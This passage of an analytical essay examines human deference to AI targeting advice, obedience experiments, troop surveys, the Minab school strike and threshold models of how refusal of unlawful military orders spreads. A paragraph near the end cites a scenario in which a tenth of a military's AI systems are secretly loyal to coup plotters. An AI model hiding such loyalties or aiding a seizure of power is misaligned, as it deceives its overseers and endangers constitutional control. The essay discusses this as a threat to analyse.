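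Deference to the algorithm also depended on how much people knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. People seem to become more trusting with a little familiarity and more careful only with a lot. Maven's user numbers roughly doubled between January and September 2026, so many of its users may have just enough familiarity to be more trusting. The differences are only a few percentage points, however, and the participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that soldiers would behave similarly on a simple identification task, but they did not test any.

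Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the imagined stakes much higher by telling participants that they were directing drone strikes and reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had told them that it could make mistakes, then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

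| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the online experiment, advice shown in a text box on a screen was almost as persuasive as advice from a talking humanoid. Participants who got the text changed their minds 65 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those advised by the humanoid.

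These results are less damning than they look, because unsure participants had good reason to follow a robot that seemed more capable than they were. Holbrook and colleagues made the task hard on purpose, and participants began only about 55 per cent confident. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Those who resisted the robot had begun about 66 per cent confident, compared with about 49 per cent for those who deferred to it. If soldiers behave similarly, they will defer most when they have little evidence of their own, as when an operator cannot see the reasons for a recommendation.

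*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about people in training for command. In the study, 62 American military cadets worked for three months on command-and-control exercises with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the cadets with a robot, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of those with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

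The cadets were therefore as open to a person's advice as to a machine's. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds on their own. But if the proportions hold more widely, replacing a human adviser with software does not make an officer more compliant. However, it lets one program advise every officer at once. A staff of ten human advisers would probably include someone who disagreed, whereas ten copies of the same program would tend to make the same recommendation.

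Researchers have found similar deference to chatbots outside the military. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate thought. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their three experiments, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Accurate advice raised their scores, and faulty advice lowered them below those of people with no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted wrong answers 80 per cent of the time.

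Refusal often starts with doubt, which AI advice may also suppress. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who received AI advice became less willing to admit that they did not know an answer, even when they had a financial incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong and did not test advice that is usually right. A targeteer has to admit that she does not know before she asks for better imagery. If a confident recommendation keeps her from admitting it, she will not begin the inquiry that Walker-Munro thinks the law requires of her.

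These experiments tested whether people notice a wrong answer, which an operator must at least be able to do to recognise an unlawful target. None of them gave anyone an unlawful order, so they did not test whether people would refuse one, and none used an adviser whose owner meant to deceive.

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a man who did not defer to a computer's warning. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a bunker that received data from Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, when it reported five missiles coming from the United States. Petrov broke protocol and declined to report a confirmed attack because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Three decades later, according to Arab News, he told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had passed the alert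 to his superiors.

Petrov shows that a person can override a machine under great pressure, but he disbelieved a warning and had received no order to fire. A closer parallel is an Israeli intelligence officer who in 2003 withheld information for an air strike he thought unlawful. Petrov doubted the warning because five missiles did not fit his rough idea of an American attack. But a president's staff who wanted to pass off a party office as a command post would choose evidence that fitted what the operators expected.

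### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows how many people can pass along a wrong target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school while classes were in session. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), based on reporting by Drop Site News, puts the dead at 156 or more, including 120 children and 26 teachers, while Arab News reports at least 168. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships and that no other country is known to have used in this war.

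President Trump at one point blamed Iran without offering evidence. NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible, according to WBOI. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026) that the school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door. Officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

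The role of AI is much less certain. The US has not disclosed whether it used AI in this strike. Cooper has confirmed that the campaign used "a variety of advanced AI tools", and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets. This makes it plausible, but does not establish, that AI played a role at Minab. Semafor's unnamed sources blamed people, not AI. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries that account and adds that the full report remains unpublished. Unnamed sources say officials want to hold it until after the elections, while a Pentagon official says the investigation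 is continuing.

In another allegation, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If this is true, officials dismissed software warnings they should have heeded, which is the reverse of automation bias. Bloomberg's account could also be true, since commanders in a hurry might accept a system's targets and dismiss its warnings to save time.

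On the reported facts, the people who carried out the strike had little chance to recognise anything unlawful. The crew of a ship firing a cruise missile cannot see the building it will hit. Semafor notes that satellite imagery showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but reviewers working from outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) finds a failure to take all feasible precautions. That differs from finding a war crime, which requires that someone wilfully attacked civilians or launched an indiscriminate attack, as the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains.

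No public evidence suggests that anyone meant to hit the school at Minab. But the people in the chain could not have told this mistake from a deliberate lie. A leader who wanted to destroy a particular school would need only a database entry that still listed it as part of a base, and an operator who trusted the entry would pass it on for the same reasons.

### Warnings, logs and legal flags

Software could also make a bad order easier to recognise. If CNN's sources are right, commanders ignored the alerts about old intelligence, but a staff working only with paper might have had no alerts at all. A log could preserve the name of whoever first claimed that the telephones in the party office belonged to fighters, even after twenty people had copied the claim. A civilian-harm tool could show every user how many people were in the building. A legal flag could mark a school or a registered party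 office and block the strike until a lawyer had approved it.

Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a drone over My Lai in place of Hugh Thompson's helicopter. It would recognise unarmed civilians and warn the soldiers on the ground by text or voice. Probasco and Jang call such a system a "coach" as long as the soldiers can ignore it. In a stronger version, the drone would record the lieutenant's decision to ignore the warning and report it to a higher headquarters. In the strongest version, it would be an "enforcer", ready to shoot, as Thompson told his crew to be. Probasco and Jang say that no such drone is possible today and do not recommend building an enforcer. A more modest system already exists in REASON, an American intelligence research project that prompts analysts to look for particular evidence or consider other explanations.

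The experiments give this case some support. People who defer to a machine's bad advice may also defer to its good advice. In the study by Holbrook and colleagues, participants who had first identified an enemy changed their minds more readily when the machine disagreed than those who had first identified civilians. A warning that civilians are present might therefore sway an operator more than a false assurance that they are not.

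These safeguards work best against errors and against crimes by subordinates. At My Lai, a report to an honest headquarters could have stopped the killing early. They work less well if the president himself wants the party office destroyed, because the drone's report goes to people who answer to him, and his staff may control which buildings are flagged.

Flags that usually work could make an unlawful order harder to recognise. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed targets are unlawful and the software flags 4 of them, with no false alarms. Only one of the 96 targets without a flag is unlawful, so an operator who sees no flag can reasonably lower her estimate of the chance that a target is unlawful from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the president's staff have removed the flag from the party office, she will lower her estimate there too, although the missing flag is no longer evidence that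 the target is lawful. Logs are somewhat harder to abuse, as long as the president's staff cannot alter them and the operator can read them before the strike.

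## How willing individuals are to refuse

A pilot may know that the building on her target list is a party office and that bombing it would be a crime, but she still has to decide whether to fly. Evidence on how people make such decisions comes from surveys, in which soldiers predict what they would do, and from laboratory experiments, in which volunteers are ordered to hurt someone. Both kinds of study are indirect, because no ethics board would let researchers give soldiers a real unlawful order.

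### What American troops say they would do

In *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, Carpenter and Santoso describe a survey of 818 active-duty American troops that their University of Massachusetts Amherst laboratory ran from 13 to 30 June 2025. They do not explain how they recruited respondents or whether they weighted the answers to match the makeup of the armed forces, so the percentages may not hold for the whole force.

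The survey asked troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words. Nine per cent said they would "obey any order", 9 per cent did not know, and 2 per cent had no comment. The remaining 80 per cent are the headline result in UMass Amherst (2025), which describes them as understanding their duty to uphold the constitution and humanitarian law even against orders. About 25 per cent wrote of a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and another 8 per cent wrote of immoral orders. Just over 40 per cent gave examples. Harming civilians was by far the most common, at 26 per cent, and others mentioned torturing prisoners or harming American troops. More respondents cited international law than American law as their standard, although an American court-martial would judge them under American law.

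Far fewer troops said they would refuse when the survey described a particular order. Depending on the order, between a third and a half were willing to disobey if told to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Reminding them that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

The order of the questions made an even larger difference. Of the troops who were first asked about a nuclear attack on a civilian city, 69 per cent said they would obey, compared with 56 per cent of those who first had to think and write about the duty to disobey. Carpenter and Santoso call these results preliminary and do not give the size of each group. If the groups were equal in size, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

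If the two groups were otherwise alike and the earlier question made nobody more obedient, about 56 of every 100 troops would say they would obey in either case, and about 31 would not say so in either case. The answer of the other 13 depends on whether they were asked the earlier question. They may know the rule but fail to apply it unless reminded, in which case a briefing on unlawful orders just before a mission could produce some real refusals. Or they may have guessed from the earlier question which answer the researchers wanted, in which case a briefing would change what they say more than what they do. The survey does not show which explanation is right. Even if the first is, more than half would still obey, and the leader who wants the city bombed would decide what goes into the briefing.

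Another survey by the same laboratory produced a lower figure. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 42 per cent of 750 veterans and active-duty personnel would refuse to take part in a nuclear attack on a civilian city, while 44 per cent would take part. Another 14 per cent chose "other", some of whom said their decision would depend on whether the United States had suffered a nuclear attack first, or on whether they trusted the president's motives. The laboratory ran the survey with the polling firm YouGov from 9 to 23 June. The survey included veterans, who no longer have to obey military orders, and it offered an answer between yes and no. Either could account for much of the difference from 69 per cent.

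Some of the troops who said they would obey may not have considered the order unlawful. OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), a second-hand summary of the survey of 818, reports that respondents also chose which acts were so obviously unlawful that they would have to disobey. Only 45 per cent chose shooting unarmed civilians, 37 per cent torturing prisoners and 35 per cent firebombing a city. If that summary is accurate, many troops fail to recognise that an act is illegal even when nobody hides the facts from them, and their stated obedience is partly a failure of the first premise. But moral or legal disapproval does not guarantee refusal. Another survey by the UMass Amherst laboratory found that 83 per cent of Americans thought a nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal, with similar results among the military-trained.

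### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the best-known experiments on obedience in 1961 and 1962. A participant acting as "teacher" was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for each mistake, with the shocks increasing to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Whenever the participant hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on.

Milgram varied the set-up many times, usually with 40 people in each version. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, and found that 44 per cent went to the end, though the rate varied greatly between versions.

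| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Basic version: experimenter present, learner audible in the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow "teachers" refuse | 4 of 40 |
| A fellow "teacher" gives the shocks while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
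| Participant chooses the strength of each shock | 1 of 40 |

In Milgram's experiments, almost nobody chose the strongest shock without an order, so most of the people who gave it did so because of the experimenter. His influence weakened when he left the room. This is mildly encouraging for armies that send orders through networks, since an order on a screen may be easier to refuse than the same order from an officer standing behind the operator. But the absent experimenter could not see what the participant did. A distant commander can still supervise the operator if his software shows him within seconds that a target is awaiting approval.

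The learner's distance had the opposite effect, with participants obeying less as the learner came closer. They obeyed most when somebody else pressed the switch. The 37 participants who obeyed in that version did a job much like the analyst's in the strike on the party office, because they supplied something the harm required and left the last step to another person. They also saw someone they believed was a fellow participant give the shocks without protest, so this version does not isolate the effect of an indirect role.

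Operators of military software often have a distant superior and an indirect role. Milgram never tested the two together, but the statistical model that Haslam and colleagues fitted gives a rough estimate of their combined effect. In the basic version of his experiment, the odds of obedience were 25 to 15, or about 1.7 to 1. In the model, the experimenter's absence multiplies the odds by about 0.32, and moving the participant away from the switch multiplies them by about 9.2. Together they give odds of about 4.9 to 1, or obedience of about 83 per cent. The second multiplier comes from a single group of 40 people, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the estimate suggests that the indirect role could easily outweigh the superior's absence.

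When two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, only 4 of 20 participants went to the end. A staff lawyer who cannot stop a strike might therefore still influence the people who hear her object, but she would not if she only recorded her objection in a field that the crew never opens.

Historians and psychologists have found serious faults in Milgram's work. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants apparently doubted the set-up was real, and that tapes show the experimenter pressing people well beyond the script. Someone who suspected the learner was acting had little reason to stop. The participants were also civilians who could walk out without breaking any law, while soldiers have sworn an oath and live among the people they would be defying. The large differences in obedience between versions of the experiment are better evidence than the overall rate, because the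 same doubts probably affected most versions.

### Taking orders from a machine

If people refused machines more readily than they refuse officers, replacing a human superior with software might make refusal more likely. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, tested whether people refuse a robot more readily than a human, using a milder form of Milgram's procedure. A professor instructed 20 participants and a humanoid robot instructed another 20. Ethical limits now stop such experiments at 150 volts, so participants had only ten buttons to press.

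Eighteen of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. The two who defied the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at button 8, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*.

Such small groups could easily hide a difference. When 18 of 20 people obey, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The method also produces so much obedience that other influences are hard to detect. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, researchers using a similar procedure told participants that they would soon receive shocks for their own mistakes. This should have made them more careful, but nearly all still pressed every button. The robot experiment therefore shows that people will hurt someone on a robot's instructions, but it does not establish that a robot has as much authority as a professor.

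A later experiment left more room for a difference between obedience to a robot and to a human. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) had a robot or a human supervise people doing dull but harmless work. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports that 63 per cent obeyed the robot and 75 per cent the human, and that people worked more slowly and less well for the robot. This probably reflected boredom more than moral judgement, though it somewhat resembles passive non-compliance.

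Researchers had written both robots' instructions, and the participants knew they were in a study, so those who obeyed the robot may have been obeying the university. Similarly, a crew that receives an automatically drafted tasking order assumes that a commander authorized it, and the order legally binds them only if one did. The experiments give little reason to hope that soldiers will refuse an order simply because it came from a machine. They don't show how people would treat a machine that plainly had no one's authority behind it.

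### Passing on a person's order

Most people in a military chain of command are intermediaries between the person who originates an order and the person who carries out its last step. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) studied people in this position and, unlike Milgram, used real but only mildly painful shocks. Each participant watched the victim's hand on a screen and told an "agent" whether to give a shock. Participants chose freely in some rounds, as commanders, and in others were intermediaries who had to pass on the experimenter's instruction, which was to shock in half of the 60 trials. The agent was a human assistant or, in some of the commanders' rounds, a simple robot. Participants earned five euro cents for every shock.

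In the first of two experiments, commanders who were free to decide ordered a shock in about 40 per cent of trials, while intermediaries passed on about 82 per cent of the experimenter's orders to shock. People were thus about twice as likely to have the victim shocked when ordered to as when they could decide for themselves.

Ten of the 40 participants in the first experiment and 10 of the 48 in the second refused for the victim's sake, changing at least some orders to shock into orders not to. Refusal was much rarer in Emilie Caspar's earlier work. She writes in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of about 800 volunteers had ever disobeyed her, 21 of them to spare the victim. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether being an intermediary explains the higher rate of refusal. Refusing may be easier for an intermediary, who can press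 a different button without confronting anybody, much as the targeteer can send back the folder.

Intermediaries also felt less responsible for the result. They rated their responsibility at about 56 per cent in both experiments, while commanders rated theirs between 76 and 86 per cent. This fits the common worry that nobody in a long chain feels answerable for what it does. Yet the two groups did not differ on an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. Researchers ask people to estimate the time between pressing a button and hearing a tone, because people tend to perceive that interval as shorter when they feel that they caused the tone. If this measure is sound, intermediaries can feel less responsible for an act while still feeling that they caused it.

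Replacing the human agent with a robot hardly changed how many shocks commanders ordered. In the first experiment they ordered an average of 24.3 through the human and 24.1 through the robot, and in the second 22.5 and 22.6. Commanders felt more responsible with the robot in the second experiment, at 86 per cent compared with 76, perhaps because there was no other person to share the blame, but there was no clear difference in the first. A commander who launches a drone may therefore feel at least as responsible as one who sends a pilot.

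However, the comparison leaves out the main reason for worrying about drones. Human Rights Watch expected autonomous weapons to remove a restraint on leaders, the fear that their orders will be refused. The experimenters had assured participants that the agent would always obey, so commanders had no reason to fear refusal even from a human agent. Caspar and colleagues also tested intermediaries only with a human agent, so nobody passed a superior's order to a robot. An officer does roughly that when he approves a strike that an autonomous weapon will carry out.

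Software like Maven may itself be the intermediary that carries a commander's order to a human operator. In a rough precedent, Milgram gave participants recorded instructions, and 15 of 40 obeyed, compared with 25 of 40 when the experimenter was in the room. But those participants knew whose voice they were hearing and whose wishes it conveyed. An operator reading an order in a queue may not know which officer wrote it, or whether any officer did. That uncertainty could weaken the order's authority, or it could leave the operator with nobody to question.

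### Soldiers' sense of responsibility

Military life seems to affect how much people feel in control of their actions. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) asked Belgian officer cadets, privates and civilian students to give real shocks to another person, sometimes by choice and sometimes under orders. The researchers used the same time-estimation measure.

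The first experiment compared 38 junior cadets with 39 civilian students. The students had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. The cadets showed no such difference, because their sense of agency was already weak when they chose freely. It made no difference whether an officer or a civilian gave the orders. In the second experiment, 27 privates and 28 junior cadets also had a similar sense of agency in both conditions, but 30 senior cadets, like the civilian students, had a stronger sense of agency when they could choose.

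Caspar and colleagues suggest that long experience of following orders weakens the sense of agency and that officer training can restore it. They checked whether cadets with a weak sense of agency had been more likely to leave the academy, but the junior cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. The explanation remains tentative because they compared different people at different stages instead of following the same cadets through training.

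These results are weak evidence about refusal, because the experiments measured how participants experienced their actions. A soldier with little sense of agency might still refuse out of respect for the law. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* is more relevant because it studied people who disobeyed. Officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed, even when they did so to spare the victim. Refusing apparently felt less like their own act. That might make refusal harder to repeat or defend to a superior, though the study did not test either.

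If rank matters in the way the Belgian experiments suggest, it also matters which jobs software replaces. Replacing privates and clerks would leave decisions to trained officers, who have a stronger sense of agency, while automating officers' staff work would leave junior operators, who have a weaker one, to approve the results.

### Saying and doing

In the survey of 818 troops, about 80 per cent could describe an unlawful order or a duty to disobey one. But on the nuclear question, only 31 to 44 per cent, depending on the order of the questions, did not say they would obey. It is unknown how closely these answers match what troops would do if given a real order. Carpenter calls this "a murkier question" in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

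People are poor at predicting obedience when they only imagine the situation. Milgram had psychiatrists read a description of the basic version of his experiment and predict the result. They expected roughly one participant in 800 to obey, but five in eight did. The psychiatrists were predicting what other people would do, but soldiers who imagine themselves refusing may make a similar mistake by picturing the victim and the law but not the officer waiting for an answer.

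Surveys could also understate refusal, because a soldier who ticks "obey" on a questionnaire has not seen the city the order targets. In Milgram's experiments, participants who had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate obeyed about half as often as those who only heard him, and the officers who let late workers through near Kafr Qasim had given no sign beforehand that they would. But this kind of refusal comes from physical closeness to the victim, which people operating software usually lack, so for them the surveys are more likely to overstate refusal than to understate it.

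Some troops told Carpenter and Santoso that they would confront their superiors. Others said they would ask questions, create a diversion, desert or, in one respondent's words, end up "becoming violently ill". A count of open refusals in a real army would miss most of these responses, so a researcher who relied on it could overestimate the gap between what soldiers say they would do and what they do. For example, it would leave out a soldier who had said he would refuse and then reported sick to avoid the order, although he more or less did what he said.

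### What refusing costs

The participants in these experiments had almost nothing to lose by refusing. An intermediary in Caspar's study who blocked all 30 shocks gave up €1.50 and perhaps endured an awkward moment with the experimenter, yet most still passed the orders on. A soldier who refuses risks a court-martial and years in prison. But the volunteers also had less reason to refuse, since the victim had consented to a mild shock. A pilot might give up her career to avoid killing forty people, even if she would never do so to spare a stranger a mild shock.

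How responsible a person feels may determine how much of that cost they will bear. Suppose an officer rates the wrong of bombing the party office at 100, multiplies that by the share of responsibility she feels, and refuses if the result exceeds the cost to herself. With the ratings from Caspar's first experiment, she would accept a personal cost of up to about 81 as a commander but only 56 as an intermediary. If refusing would end her career, and she rates that loss at 70, she would refuse as a commander and comply as an intermediary. Nobody has shown that people weigh orders this way, but if they do, adding steps between the decision and the bombing could reduce refusal even when everyone knows the order is unlawful.

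Soldiers who refuse an order risk the disapproval of their comrades as well as punishment by a court. An army mental health team questioned more than 1,700 American troops between August and October 2006, according to RFE/RL. The Los Angeles Times' *Fight by the rules, U.S. forces are told* reports that fewer than half of the Marines and slightly more than half of the soldiers said they would turn in a comrade who had killed or injured a civilian. Reporting a comrade is different from refusing an order, but both set a person against people whose help he may need the next day. An operator at a desk far from the fighting depends less on his colleagues to stay alive, so he may risk less by defying them.

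Senior officers can often leave the military before they have to refuse an order. Just Security's *What do future U.S. generals think about dissent, disobedience and resignation* describes an anonymous survey of 221 officers at three American war colleges, most of whom thought that officers should use moral discretion when necessary. The respondents made up only 18 per cent of the students, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. A colonel with a pension can act on such views by retiring, but a young drone operator with years left on her contract cannot. The order also still stands for the colonel's successor.

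Obeying an order can also carry legal risk. Senator Elissa Slotkin, one of the six lawmakers in the video on illegal orders, said serving troops had told her they worried about their own liability for actions such as the boat strikes, according to Asia Times. That fear could encourage refusal, but only among people who expect a later government or court to pursue them. The president's threats against the lawmakers were immediate and public, while any prosecution for the strikes would be years away and depend on who held office by then.

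Software could make refusal more or less risky. Passive non-compliance carries little risk only as long as it passes for caution. If the system records when each folder reached the targeteer and how long she kept it, her commander can see a three-hour delay and ask her to explain it. The same record could protect her if it showed that she had asked for evidence and never received any, provided that an honest investigator read it.

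## How refusal spreads: thresholds and cascades

The risk of refusing an order depends partly on how many other people refuse it. A commander can court-martial one pilot and find another, but he cannot easily do that with a whole squadron, so a pilot who would never refuse alone might refuse after nine others had. In Milgram's experiments, far fewer participants went on to 450 volts once two fellow "teachers" had refused.

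The third premise of the argument from refusal is that refusals spread or come from people in necessary posts. Mathematical models of how refusal spreads help explain why the same order might lead to one refusal in one unit and a hundred in another.

### Granovetter's model

The standard model comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before he will. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any choice between two options that depends on what others do, such as whether to join a strike or walk out of a lecture. When the choice is whether to refuse an order, an operator with a threshold of 0 refuses even if nobody else does, and one with a threshold of 30 refuses only after 30 others have.

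A threshold combines everything that affects the decision, including conscience, fear of prison and the opinion of comrades. A principled colonel with a pension to lose and an indifferent private with nothing to lose might both wait for five others to refuse first. A person's threshold also depends on the situation, so the same colonel could have a threshold of 0 for an order to shoot prisoners and 60 for an order to close a newspaper.

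Milgram's results give a rough idea of how thresholds might be distributed. In the basic version of his experiment, a little over a third of participants stopped without seeing anyone else refuse. In the version with two refusing colleagues, nine in ten stopped. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a little over a third of participants had a threshold of 0, slightly more than half had a threshold of 1 or 2, and one in ten had a threshold above 2. Soldiers risk far more than Milgram's volunteers did, so their thresholds are probably higher.

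To predict how many operators will refuse, let F(x) be the share whose threshold is at most x. If a share r has refused so far, everyone with a threshold of r or less refuses next, which brings the total to F(r). Starting from zero, the share of refusers grows to F(0), then to F(F(0)), and so on. It settles at the lowest value of x where F(x) = x, because everyone willing to refuse at that level has already done so.

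Suppose 100 operators have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The operator with threshold 0 refuses on her own. Her refusal is enough for the one with threshold 1, their two refusals are enough for the one with threshold 2, and the cascade continues until all 100 have refused. Now replace the operator whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first operator still refuses, but the cascade stops there because everyone else needs to see at least two refusals.

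The two crews' average thresholds differ by a hundredth of a point. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first of two such crowds as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. An inquiry into the two crews would probably make the same mistake, concluding that one was mutinous and the other loyal.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve (normal distribution) for a group of 100. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation, which measures how much people's thresholds differ. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the number who eventually acted climbed slowly to about 6. Just above 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. A wider spread means more people with very low thresholds, and past that point there are enough of them to get everyone with a middling threshold to join. With a still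 wider spread, the number who act falls again because more people will never join.

Average willingness to refuse is therefore a poor predictor of whether refusal will spread. The surveys of American troops recorded what each respondent said they would do, but not how many others would have to refuse first, so two units with identical answers could behave very differently.

Chance also affects how far refusal spreads. Granovetter imagined a city with equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, from which a crowd of 100 gathers at random. He calculated a 37 per cent chance that the crowd contains nobody willing to start, and a 14 per cent chance that it contains one such person but nobody willing to go second. If night shifts formed in the same way, about half would produce no more than one refusal of a given order, while in others almost everyone might refuse. A president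 who tried an unlawful order on one shift would therefore learn little about how the next would respond.

### Hidden opposition

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) presents a related model in which people react to what they expect others to do, rather than to what others are already doing, as Granovetter's operators do. Each person has a private preference and a public one, which may differ. Publicly siding with the government or the opposition brings rewards that grow with that side's expected support, but pretending to hold a view is psychologically uncomfortable. A person who dislikes the government will therefore support it in public until he expects the opposition to be large enough.

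In one of Kuran's numerical examples, no opposition and total opposition are both stable. If people expect less than 20 per cent of society to oppose the government, opposition shrinks to nothing, and if they expect more, it grows until everyone has joined. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how a rumour that pushes expectations past the tipping point could produce mass opposition when years of growing anger had not. In another example, a fifth of the population comes to want change as strongly as anyone can, yet nobody acts because everyone still expects to be alone.

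An army in this condition would look completely loyal. Officers who privately thought the strike on the party office was a crime would carry out its preliminary steps without complaint, and each would take the others' silence for agreement. Their silence would mislead the president too. Kuran notes that in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Kuran also gives people different weights, since a lieutenant stationed in the capital matters more to a regime's survival than a peasant in a remote district.

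One objection to Kuran's model is that after an uprising, people can easily claim there was hidden opposition, even though nobody could have seen it beforehand. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, points out that a nation of people hiding their views looks the same as a contented one until an uprising. This makes the model less useful for forecasting. But if Kuran is right, soldiers' outward obedience is also poor evidence that they will keep obeying.

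### Coups and expectations

During a coup, soldiers' expectations about who will win can matter more than which side they prefer. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds when the armed forces come to believe that it will. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, summarises the argument in the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers do not want to fight other soldiers from their own country, so in a crisis most of them try to end up on the winning side. The plotters' main task is to persuade each unit that the others have already accepted the new government.

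This explains why plotters seize radio stations. They announce that the senior generals support them, without exaggerating so much that nobody believes it, and each hour without a denial makes the claim more credible. Davidson describes another tactic from the book, in which the plotters gather the military's senior commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. Only some have, but if nobody objects, each leaves believing that all the others agreed.

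An army of officers who all dislike a coup may still accept it if each expects the others to. Suppose an officer rates ending up on the losing side at −10 and going along with a successful coup at 0. He prefers the constitution, so he rates helping to defeat the coup at +3. If p is the probability that the other units resist, resisting is worth 3p − 10(1 − p) to him and going along is worth −10p. Resisting is the better choice only if p is above about 43 per cent. The threshold would be 50 per cent for an officer with no preference, and 33 per cent even for one who rated defeating the coup at +10.

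Refusing to act may not be enough to stop a coup. The strike on the party office fails if nobody will fly the aircraft. But plotters who already have enough troops to occupy the capital need only inaction from the rest, so a colonel who stays in his barracks is helping them. Davidson suggests that a tenth of an army could take power this way even if two-thirds of the army favoured the old government, as long as the majority did not know it was the majority. He thinks it would also be enough for 10 per cent of a military's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90 per cent stood by in a constitutional crisis. An AI system that refuses to take sides is therefore a safeguard only when the leader needs it to act.

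### Common knowledge

Even if every general at the plotters' meeting privately knew that most of the others opposed the coup, they might all stay silent. Each could count on the others to speak up only if he knew that they also knew about the opposition. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe added common knowledge as a requirement of the threshold model by assuming that people reason about what others know before they take a risk.

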